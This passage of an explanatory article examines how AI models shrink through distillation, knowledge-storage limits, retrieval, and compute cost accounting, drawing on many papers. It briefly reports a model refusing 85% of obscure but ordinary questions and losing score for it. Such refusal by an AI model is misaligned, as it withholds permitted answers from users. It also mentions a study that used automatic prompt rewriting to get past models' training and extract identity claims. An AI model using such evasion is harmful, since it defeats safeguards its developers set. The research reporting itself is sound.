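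Mistral's results are more favorable to compression. Ministral 3 14B nearly matches its 24-billion-parameter teacher on MMLU-Redux (82.0 against 82.7) and beats it on MATH (67.6 against 55.8), so by these tests it is denser than its teacher. It scores lower on TriviaQA's factual questions (74.9 against 79.3), and the 3-billion-parameter version drops to 59.2.

Across the three sizes, the Ministral models score close to Qwen3 models of similar size on most tests, although Mistral trained them on at most a twelfth as much text. Learning from a teacher can evidently replace a great deal of overtraining. Pruning also contributed, though, because the Ministral models started with parameters that already contained much of what the larger model had learned.

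The benefit of distillation also varies with the teacher and the length of training. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* experiments, students performed better with a small teacher in short training runs and with a large teacher in long ones. *T5Gemma 2* (2025), which covers another family of Google models, reports mixed results and argues that the effect depends heavily on the capacity of both teacher and student.

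### How many models have learned from others?

Distillation would explain little of the overall trend if few developers used it, even if its benefit were large. Google and Mistral describe their teacher models openly, but many developers do not. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Lee, Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for traces of teachers in the models' answers.

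Lee and colleagues asked eight models about their identity and origins, using software that automatically rewrites prompts to get past a model's training. If another company's model answered that it was Claude, for instance, it had probably learned from Claude's text. In a second test, a judge model rated how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). The researchers concluded that most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions.

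The two tests do not always agree. The instruction-trained Llama-3.1-70B had the least similar answers of all the models tested, at 3.63, but its base model falsely claimed another identity more often than any other model in a comparison of base and instruction-trained versions. One plausible reason is that the base model was trained on ordinary web pages containing ChatGPT conversations, and Meta's later training mostly trained it not to repeat their claims.

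The similarity score is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned from a teacher. Phi-4, whose developers say they used GPT-4o as a teacher, scored 4.05, lower than DeepSeek-V3 (4.10) and Alibaba's Qwen-Max (4.17). Lee and colleagues showed that further training on GPT-4o's answers made a small Qwen model's answers more similar, but they trained and tested it on the same data. Two models may also give similar answers because they learned from similar human text. These tests can raise suspicion about a model's origins but can't show how much of its ability came from a teacher.

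### Why nobody can divide the gain exactly

Developers often withhold the details needed to work out precisely how much each cause contributed. The training sections of *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describe a process similar to Gemma 3's, which included distillation, but don't give the number of training tokens or name a teacher. People outside Google therefore can't tell how much of E2B's improvement came from more text, a better teacher or longer reasoning.

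Full disclosure would not completely solve the problem. Gemma 4's training data run to January 2025, and people had been posting chatbot answers online since ChatGPT's release more than two years earlier. A developer who never uses a teacher model still trains on some text generated by one. Developers can also use a teacher to select human-written text, as phi-1's developers did with GPT-4's ratings, and a study of this kind would probably count the effect as better data rather than distillation.

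The causes also interact, so their combined effect can't be calculated from their separate effects. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual improvements, they got 21.7-fold, but the same improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Suppose that training on more text alone raises a model's density from 1 to 3, distillation alone raises it to 2, and both together raise it to 4. Distillation then doubles the density of the model trained on less text but adds only a third to that of the model trained on more. Because its effect depends on the amount of training text, neither figure is distillation's share of the total gain.

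Researchers could measure both effects directly by training the same small model four times, on a little text and on a lot, each with and without a teacher, using only pages written before ChatGPT. For the 4-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the two long runs alone would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama-3 8B.

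## How small can a capable model become?

If the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every 3.5 months, it falls about elevenfold a year. A score that takes a trillion parameters today would take about a billion in just under three years, few enough to run on a phone. But the same calculation gives a million parameters after about six years and a single parameter after less than twelve, so the trend has to stop before then.

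The best-understood obstacle to shrinking a model is storage. A model can work out the sum of two numbers from general rules, but it has to store in its parameters the year a particular college opened, and each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information.

### How many facts fit in a model?

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. Recording one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits, so the result of a coin toss takes 1 bit and one name out of 1,024 takes 10.

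In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, with software choosing each person's details at random from fixed lists. The researchers used this data because they could calculate exactly how many bits there were to learn.

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
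| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |

Without the name, the total is about 47.6 bits per person. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses this figure in a later version of the experiment.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on up to 20 million biographies and used each model's errors to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when the training text stated every fact 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit per parameter when it stated every fact 100 times.

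At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. That is enough for the details of about 290 million people at about 48 bits each, or for 1.6 billion founding years at roughly 9 bits each, though the names would take extra space. Allen-Zhu and Li believe 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Their comparison is loose because nobody has measured how many bits of knowledge the 20 billion words in those sources contain.

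Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) reported a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the trained models helped compress those strings. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 25 billion bits, or 530 million biographies. But the models in their capacity table all have fewer than 7 million parameters, so this estimate extrapolates to a model more than a thousand times larger. Reciting a random string is also easier than using a fact to answer a question, which is the ability Allen-Zhu and Li had in mind.

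Either figure rules out the simple extrapolation for facts. A model with a billion parameters can hold at most 2 to 4 billion bits. If a trillion-parameter model has filled even a hundredth of its capacity with facts, it holds about 20 billion bits of them, which is more than the small model can store.

Real models are probably well below the limit, so they have some room to improve. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge, even though each fact appeared 100 times. Putting a marker similar to a website's name in front of the useful text raised this to half. Better training text can therefore increase the number of facts stored per parameter, but it can't keep doubling it.

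Compressing the parameters also has limits. In the same experiments, rounding each parameter to 8 bits lost no knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. A gigabyte of memory fits twice as many 4-bit parameters as 8-bit ones, but the 4-bit parameters would hold only 1.4 billion bits of knowledge, compared with 2 billion for the 8-bit ones. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, and others may do better.

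Developers can also move facts to cheaper storage. *MeKi* (2026) describes small models with large lookup tables that a device can keep outside its main memory. With the active parameters and training text held fixed, the models' predictions improved steadily with the logarithm of the tables' size. The tables still take up space, but they add little computation per token.

### Do newer models store facts more efficiently?

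In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI looked for this kind of progress in real models. Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. Li set the tiers using six "landmark" models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question went into the third tier if the third landmark could answer it and the second could not. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Portugal, and the fourth includes one about the founding year of a teachers' university in Taiwan. Many of the hardest questions ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and one paper, colleague or institution connected with that person.

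Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, every tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the active number, as one would expect if all the parameters store facts. Reasoning before answering added only 2.3 points on average and did not help in the hardest tier.

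Li then fitted a formula to 100 open-weight models with known release dates:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × (release date in months)

Here b was 0.149, so doubling a model's size raises its accuracy by about 0.045, or 4.5 points. If facts followed the densing law, models of a fixed size would gain that much every 3.5 months, and c would be about 0.0129. Li's estimate was 0.0013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so it is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate implies a doubling time of about three years, and the top of the interval implies about 14 months. Models of a fixed size may therefore be slowly getting better at storing facts, but at a rate far below the densing law's.

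The same calculation on scores that developers published for better-known tests gives very different rates.

| Test | What it mainly tests | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 30 | 2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 0.8 points |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 30 | 0.6 points |
| SimpleQA | Isolated facts | 10 | 0.03 points |

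Small models have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Their gain on MMLU suggests that they have also become better at common academic knowledge, which training text repeats many times.

#### What the critics accept

Li says the result falsifies the densing law, but Benjamin and Lawrence disagree. The two sides are close in practice, because Li accepts that the law holds for reasoning and other procedures.

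The critics' other objections are more serious. They judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong. One asks which country Cape Simpson is in, but Greenland, Alaska and Antarctica each have a cape of that name. A quarter of the questions about researchers involve a name shared by at least two well-cited people. Li's code also raised negative scores to zero, although the paper stated otherwise. This made small models look better, because they guess wrongly more often.

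Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since removed 89 questions and changed the scoring, and now estimates 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. An estimate this sensitive to scoring choices is weak evidence of a proprietary model's real size. The flat trend over time is much more robust. Benjamin and Lawrence allowed for differences between developers and model families, left out the landmark models and changed the scoring, and the monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero throughout.

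Greater caution in newer models could still hide some progress, because a model that refuses to answer gets no credit for questions it could have answered correctly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored about 21 points lower overall. But the trend was also flat under the original scoring, which favored caution by deducting a point for a wrong answer and nothing for a refusal.

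Neither side has fixed a weakness in how the questions were chosen. Li kept questions that larger landmark models could answer and smaller ones could not, so the selection favors questions where size matters.

Whether a model knows a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the training text, as well as on the model's size. Across 78 questions, visits to a subject's Wikipedia page correlated strongly (0.77) with the share of models that knew the answer. A developer could probably fill a small model's limited space with facts from one field by repeating them more often in the training text.

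### Does reasoning need size?

The formula that Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted to the best attainable scores also shows how much model size still mattered at the latest date in their data. The figures below for the smallest and largest models are calculated from that formula, assuming it uses natural logarithms.

| Parameters | Hardest MATH problems | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 73% | 27% |
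| 13 billion | 94% | 52% |
| 130 billion | 99% | 76% |

A tenfold increase in model size multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nearly six on the mathematics test and by about three on MMLU-Pro. The advantage of large models in mathematics looks small mainly because the mathematics test has become too easy.

Larger models still outperform smaller ones on harder problems. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) tested pairs of models from the same family on mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Qwen3-32B averaged 65.8% and Qwen3-8B 59.4%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B averaged 66.9% and gpt-oss-20B 59.5%. The larger models had four to six times as many parameters and scored 6 or 7 percentage points higher.

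To find out why, Lin and Huang picked about 220 questions on which the larger model did far better over ten attempts, and had Gemini 3 Pro compare the models' written reasoning. The larger models more often started from the conditions any answer must satisfy, then used them to rule out possibilities and check their steps. The smaller models relied more on trial and error. Lin and Huang told Gemini which model was right and asked it to explain that model's success, so it may have found reasons that a blind comparison would not have found.

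If the explanation is correct, much of the gap comes from a better method, and a small model can learn methods from a teacher's reasoning traces. Li measured gains of 2 points a month on GPQA, and at that rate newer small models would close a gap of this size in three or four months.

Large models have a bigger advantage on longer problems. Among the R1 students that Laber and colleagues tested, the length of the list a model could add up grew as its parameter count to the power 0.69, so a student a tenth of the size could add up a list about a fifth as long. These students all had the same teacher and training data, so the result isn't a fixed limit for small models. A small model also doesn't need to add the numbers itself if it can run a simple program.

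#### Reasoning without writing it down

The reasoning models in these comparisons write out their steps. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing each token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it use all its layers again for the next step.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on problems that required tracking a series of swaps. When Qwen3 models had to answer immediately, they got between 9% and 58% of the two-swap problems right. With four or more swaps, even the capable models almost always failed. The researchers also altered individual steps in the models' written reasoning. The larger and more capable the model, the more its answer depended on those steps, until the effect leveled off.

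Small models may need to write more to make up for their size. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) argues from theory that the best number of reasoning steps falls as models become larger and more capable. But Laber and colleagues found that correct answers from models distilled from R1 were about equally long at every size. The theory fits the two Inkling models better, since the smaller one writes about four times as many tokens per task.

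### Can search replace stored facts?

If facts take up most of the space in a model, a developer could leave them out and let the model look them up in documents. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 gigabytes of plain text, which fits easily on a laptop. The model would still have to detect when it needs a fact, find the right passage and use it correctly.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Search, Do not Guess* that small models fail at the beginning of this process. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters had less stored knowledge than larger models, yet it searched less often and made up answers instead. Training it on the searches of a 32-billion-parameter teacher helped only a little, because the teacher often relied on memorized knowledge that the student lacked. Liu and colleagues then kept only the training examples in which the teacher looked everything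 up. The scores below measure how closely the words in the model's answers match those in the correct answers.

| Model | HotpotQA | Frames | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, before training | 42.3 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary distillation | 47.9 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| 1.7 billion, trained to always search | 57.6 | 25.2 | 10.0 |
| 8 billion | 58.2 | 30.2 | 16.0 |
| 32 billion (teacher) | 60.3 | 36.6 | 21.0 |

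The trained model nearly matched one almost five times its size on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, though its training questions came from the same collection. On BrowseComp-Plus, a harder search test, its score was less than half its teacher's.

Liu and colleagues also took 926 questions that the teacher had answered correctly and gave the small model the passages the teacher had found for them. The small model then answered 74.7% correctly. Finding the evidence was a large part of its problem, but it still failed on about a quarter of the questions when given the evidence.

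In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) took questions that models could not answer alone and gave them a passage containing the answer. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters still answered only 14.6% of these questions correctly. Adding a passage also made the model fail on 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without one.

This result deserves less weight because the models were older and compressed to 4 bits, and the scoring demanded an exact match. Accepting wordy or partial answers would raise the 14.6% figure to about 21%. The passages are a bigger problem. Pandey searched a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia for each answer's words and found a match for three-quarters of the questions. Many of those passages probably contained the words by coincidence and didn't answer the question.

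A more controlled experiment suggests that giving a model documents to search and making it larger work best together. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them document collections of different sizes to search. In most cases, a collection of only one token per parameter provided at least 91% of the benefit. The documents raised the probability of the correct answer most in the smallest models, but accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose most in the larger ones, which were better at using the documents to tell the correct answer from the wrong options.

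#### Long searches on the web

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the open web, which often means reading more than 20 pages for one question. *RE-TRAC* (2026) reports scores between 22% and 30% for three models with 4 billion parameters. The best of them was trained on searches by GLM-4.7, a much larger model. By comparison, *SearchArt* (2026) lists 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

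Part of the difficulty is the amount of text. According to *LiteResearcher* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model often reaches its 128,000-token limit before it finds the answer. Giving it a way to manage its memory raised its score from 20.3% to 27.5%. The same model scored 71.3% on the text questions of GAIA, a test of practical research tasks.

Large models may also have an unfair advantage on BrowseComp because its questions do not change. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) warns that a model may have already memorized an answer and search only to confirm it. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses newer information to avoid this. Without search tools, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored only about 1 to 5% on this benchmark, whatever their size. With tools, the score on the English questions rose from 25.0% for the 27-billion-parameter model to 42.0% for the 397-billion-parameter model. Since even the largest model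 could answer very few questions without tools, it must have been better at searching, perhaps because it had learned more about where to look.

Good training can close much of this gap for medium-sized models. SearchArt-27B gained 12.29 points on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, reaching about 74%, almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 74.8%. No 4-billion-parameter model in these studies comes close, and the one from *RE-TRAC* scores 36.1% on the same test.

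### Which abilities shrink?

The ability to solve self-contained problems seems to be the most compressible, especially in mathematics and programming. Models of a given size now hold somewhat more common knowledge but hardly any more obscure facts, and the storage limit is a good reason to expect little improvement on obscure facts in the future. Long searches are harder to classify because small models have become much better at them, but larger models still do better, even when the answer is new to every model.

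Many practical tasks need both skills and facts, and the facts then set a minimum size. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which 900 billion hold skills and language and 100 billion hold obscure facts. These numbers are invented, and real models don't divide their parameters so neatly. If the part for skills halves every 3.5 months and the part for facts stays the same, the sizes in billions of parameters are:

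| | Skills and language | Obscure facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| After 1 year | 84 | 100 | 184 |
| After 2 years | 8 | 100 | 108 |
| After 3 years | 0.7 | 100 | 101 |

The model shrinks fivefold in the first year and then almost stops shrinking. A search tool that replaced nine-tenths of the stored facts would reduce the final total to about 11 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. For a task that needs no obscure facts, only the parameters in the skills column matter. Researchers have no equivalent for skills of the 2-bit limit for facts, so nobody knows how few parameters skills need.

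## Does distillation save compute once the teacher is counted?

Distillation requires training a teacher and running it to produce the text or probabilities that the student will imitate. Whether distillation saves compute depends on whether the compute for those two steps is counted in the student's total.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford measured whether distillation saves compute in the first phase of training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that distillation saves compute, up to a point, if the teacher already exists or has other uses. For a developer who has no teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is the better choice.

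### Predicting how good a student will be

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into training it. For ordinary training, Busbridge and colleagues use

L = E + (A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β))^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly.

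To find a similar law for distillation, they ran three sets of experiments:

1. They took six teachers, with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, and used each to train students of many sizes on fixed compute budgets.
2. They fixed four students, with 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, and varied the size and training text of the teachers.
3. They paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and trained each student for several different lengths of time.

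The students learned only from the teacher's full probabilities, on text the teacher had not seen. The second set of experiments showed that a teacher's size and training affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large teacher trained briefly produce equally good students if they predict text equally well.

The resulting law is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c) × (1 + (L_T / (d × L_0))^(1/f))^(−g × f) × (A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β))^γ

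L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. L_0 is the loss the student would reach with ordinary training on the same amount of text. N and D now describe the student, and the constants have new values.

Everything after the plus sign is the student's error in imitating the teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, and grows as the teacher improves, because better predictions are harder to imitate. The law predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. As written, the law can't predict a lower loss for a student than for its teacher, although some large students in the experiments did achieve lower losses than weak teachers.

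### The capacity gap

Improving the teacher lowers the first term of the law and raises the second, so beyond some point a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on the teacher's training as well as its size. On an artificial puzzle for small networks, students got worse when the teacher became too large, and also when a teacher of fixed size had trained on more data.

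The paper includes a simple mathematical model of how this can happen. To use invented numbers, suppose a task consists of ten equally important patterns, each with a strength of 1, and the student can represent only four of them. The teacher can represent more patterns, but the squares of its strengths can't add up to more than 4.

| | Teacher learns 4 patterns | Teacher learns 9 patterns |
|---|---|---|
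| Strength of each pattern | 1 | 2/3 |
| Teacher's squared error | 6 | 2 |
| Student's squared error | 6 | 6.4 |

The second teacher is much better overall, but it represents the student's four patterns less accurately to make room for five that the student can't learn. Language models have no such clear limit on what they can learn, so the example shows only one way a gap could arise.

The gap also appears in reasoning. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained Qwen2.5 models on school and competition mathematics, with teachers grading the students' own answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter students did better with each larger teacher. The researchers ran each pairing only once, so some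 of the smaller differences may be luck.

A developer can often avoid the problem by choosing a weaker teacher, which also takes less compute to run. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) paired 24 teachers with one student of 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. Even teachers that were smaller than the student, or had seen less text, could improve the student. This required combining the ordinary loss with the loss against the teacher's probabilities in the right proportion. Busbridge and colleagues used only the loss against the teacher's probabilities.

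### Four ways to count the cost

The full cost of distillation has three parts:

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The total compute for distillation has three parts: training the student, which has N_S parameters, on D_S tokens; running the teacher, which has N_T parameters, on the same tokens; and training the teacher on its own D_T tokens. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about 2. Busbridge and colleagues use slightly higher figures because small models spend relatively more computation on relating distant parts of a text.

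Suppose a developer trains a student with 2 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using a teacher with 10 billion parameters that was trained on 2 trillion tokens. These sizes are invented, but the four situations come from the paper.

| Situation | Costs that count | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher exists and its outputs are already stored | Student training | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| The teacher exists but has to run for this student | Student training and teacher outputs | 3.2 × 10^22 |
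| The teacher needs training, but many students will share its stored outputs | Student training and teacher training | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| The teacher needs training and has only one student | All three | 1.5 × 10^23 |

In the second situation, running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student.

Suppose that ordinary training would need 5 × 10^22 FLOP to make an equally good small model. Distillation uses about a third less compute than that if the teacher already exists, but three times as much if the developer has to train the teacher for this one student. A developer who makes several students of the same kind can spread the teacher's training compute across them. With seven students, distillation takes 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP per student, slightly less than ordinary training.

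#### What the law predicts for each case

When the teacher's training compute isn't counted, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain compute budget, which is higher for larger students. Above that budget, ordinary training matches it. A student's size limits how well it can ever predict text, and distillation only brings it to that limit faster. If the teacher is badly matched to the student, long distillation gives a worse result than ordinary training.

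Busbridge and colleagues estimate that distilling a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4 takes about three-quarters of the compute of ordinary training. For a 10-billion-parameter student and a loss of 2.2, it takes about half. The paper presents these figures as including the teacher's training, but that contradicts its finding that ordinary training always takes less compute when the teacher's training is counted. The figures probably apply when the teacher already exists and only has to be run.

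When the teacher's training compute is counted, distillation never produces a better small model than ordinary training with the same total compute. Busbridge and colleagues say we should expect this, because otherwise the best way to fit a small model to a body of text would be to fit a different model first and then imitate it.

That argument depends on compute being the scarce resource. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that when text is scarce instead, self-distillation can produce a better model than well-tuned ordinary training.

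The best kind of teacher also depends on which compute is counted. If only the compute for running the teacher counts, the best choice is a small, heavily overtrained model. If training the teacher also counts, but its outputs can be stored and reused, the best choice is a model with the usual balance between parameters and training text. A company that already overtrains a model to serve its customers cheaply therefore has a suitable teacher without using any more compute for training it.

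All these results come from C4, a collection of English web pages, and most of the models scored close to chance on tests of mathematics and academic knowledge. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad conclusions to hold for students that learn from a teacher's written text, but did not test this. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the law covers only distillation on existing text. A student trained on reasoning traces usually starts from a finished base model, so the compute is divided very differently.

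### The bill for one of R1's students

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model is a good example because the company published much of the data needed to estimate its cost. The prices below cover only computing.

| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher's base model, DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.5 million (reported) |
| Training it to reason | 0.3 to 1 × 10^23 | $284,000 |
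| Generating the student's training text | 1 to 4 × 10^21 | $10,000 |
| Training the student's base model, Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | $4 million to $19 million |
| Training the student on the teacher's text | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 | $2,000 to $14,000 |

#### The teacher

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in its first phase of training, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI defends a similar figure, about 3 × 10^24. The price comes from a Second Thoughts blog post, *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, which notes that V3's full cost was much higher.

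*DeepSeek-R1* reports 142,000 hours of reinforcement learning on Nvidia H800 chips, which DeepSeek prices at $2 an hour. The total covers both R1 and R1-Zero, an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Converting the hours to FLOP requires an estimate of how much of the chips' peak speed the training used. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, which gives the range in the table. Epoch AI puts R1's total at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the sum of the figures for the base model and reinforcement learning. By either estimate, nearly all the compute went into the base model.

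#### The student

DeepSeek does not say how much text Qwen2.5-32B was trained on. If it was 18 trillion tokens, training took 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about as much compute as the teacher's base model took. The student has a twentieth as many parameters as the teacher, but it uses all of them on every token, while the teacher uses only some of its own. Running the student instead of the teacher therefore reduces memory use far more than it reduces computation.

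One pass through the student's 4.3 billion tokens of training text takes 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP, and DeepSeek made two or three. The price follows from

price = FLOP / (peak speed × share of peak used × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI assumes that an H800 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, that this kind of training uses 15 to 35% of that peak, and that each chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. This gives 1,300 to 4,600 chip-hours, or $2,000 to $14,000. The same assumptions give the range for the Qwen base model.

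Generating the training text took another 5,000 chip-hours, so the two copying steps together cost roughly $10,000 to $30,000. They used less than a thousandth of the compute that went into the two base models. The cost estimate leaves out any failed attempts and all wages, including those of the people who checked some of the data.

#### Who pays which part?

Someone who can download the base model and already has the teacher's text pays only for the last step, which costs a few thousand dollars. A company that can use the teacher but trains its own base model has to spend millions. A laboratory with no teacher has to develop one or find another way to train the student to reason.

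The table understates how much compute that laboratory would need, because AI companies use most of their research and development compute for experiments, not final training runs. R1 may also have benefited from earlier models. DeepSeek did not deliberately train V3's base model on generated text, but it found that some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

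Busbridge and colleagues would expect distillation from a teacher like R1 to save compute, because DeepSeek also offered R1 to users and trained six students on the same text. If all of R1's compute were counted toward the 32-billion-parameter student alone, that student would have taken about twice as much compute as its base model.

### Could the student have learned to reason without a teacher?

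The most direct test is the DeepSeek run mentioned earlier, which applied more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to the same base model. The table adds results from benchmarks other than AIME 2024.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
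| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on every test, with the largest gap in hard mathematics. That gap remained when each model gave its most common answer out of 64 attempts. The distilled model then scored 83.3% on AIME, compared with 60.0% for the other model.

Reinforcement learning probably also used more compute than training the distilled student on R1's text. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so 10,000 steps required about 5 million answers. If these averaged 5,000 tokens, the model generated about 26 billion tokens. Generating each token, evaluating it with two versions of the model and training on it takes about ten operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^21 FLOP in all. That is three to five times the compute used to train the student.

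The same method worked much better on the larger model. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero uses only slightly more parameters per token than the Qwen model, but has 671 billion in total. The two base models also learned from different data, and R1-Zero could write longer answers late in training, so size may not explain the whole difference.

DeepSeek had even less success with its first small models, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

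Reinforcement learning worked better in a later attempt with Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Alibaba released the model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, so its training data could not have included traces from such models. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-trained version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. A small model can therefore develop some reasoning ability without a reasoning teacher, and in a narrow field it can beat a much more general model. The model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer base model.

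#### Later small models

The argument for a teacher looks weaker in some later experiments. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained more from distillation than from reinforcement learning on the same questions. This contrasts with the common view, repeated in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), that only distillation can add new reasoning.

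Bao and colleagues also trained models of five sizes directly with reinforcement learning, then used each one to teach a copy of its base model. At every size, the student's best score was within half a percentage point of its teacher's. Using a teacher larger than the student usually helped little and sometimes hurt.

Several differences could explain why DeepSeek found such a large advantage for distillation. Bao and colleagues used easier problems, and the students learned only from grades on their own answers, while R1's students copied complete solutions from a much stronger model. A teacher seems to help most when the problems are too hard for the student to find good solutions by trial and error.

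Distillation may use less compute than reinforcement learning even when both reach the same score. In the Qwen3 comparison, it took a tenth as many chip-hours and produced a better model. According to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), each update takes about the same compute with either method, so most of a saving like this must come from fewer updates or shorter answers. In one of that paper's experiments, a method combining the two soon took less time per step than reinforcement learning, despite using a larger teacher, because the student learned to write shorter answers.

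#### Small teachers for large students

Distillation can also go from a small model to a large one, so a laboratory could run reinforcement learning once on a small model and then use that model to teach larger ones. Bao and colleagues found that the larger student beat its smaller teacher in every pair they tried. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher, which had half a billion parameters and solved at most about 41% of the problems itself.

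Much of that score must have come from the larger model's existing abilities, and the student reached 87.3% with a teacher of its own size. Passing the skill up through models of intermediate size did not help either. The method might reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning, but in R1's case reinforcement learning took at most about 3% of the teacher's compute, so a new large model would still need most of its compute.

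*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The experiments support the first claim better than the second, because none was designed to produce an ability that no existing model had.

### How much compute does a copier save?

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether companies with a tenth of the leading laboratories' compute could keep up with them. One way would be to train on text generated by the leaders' models. Epoch AI estimated that this could let a company come close to the leaders across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, and that the saving could be much larger for narrow abilities.

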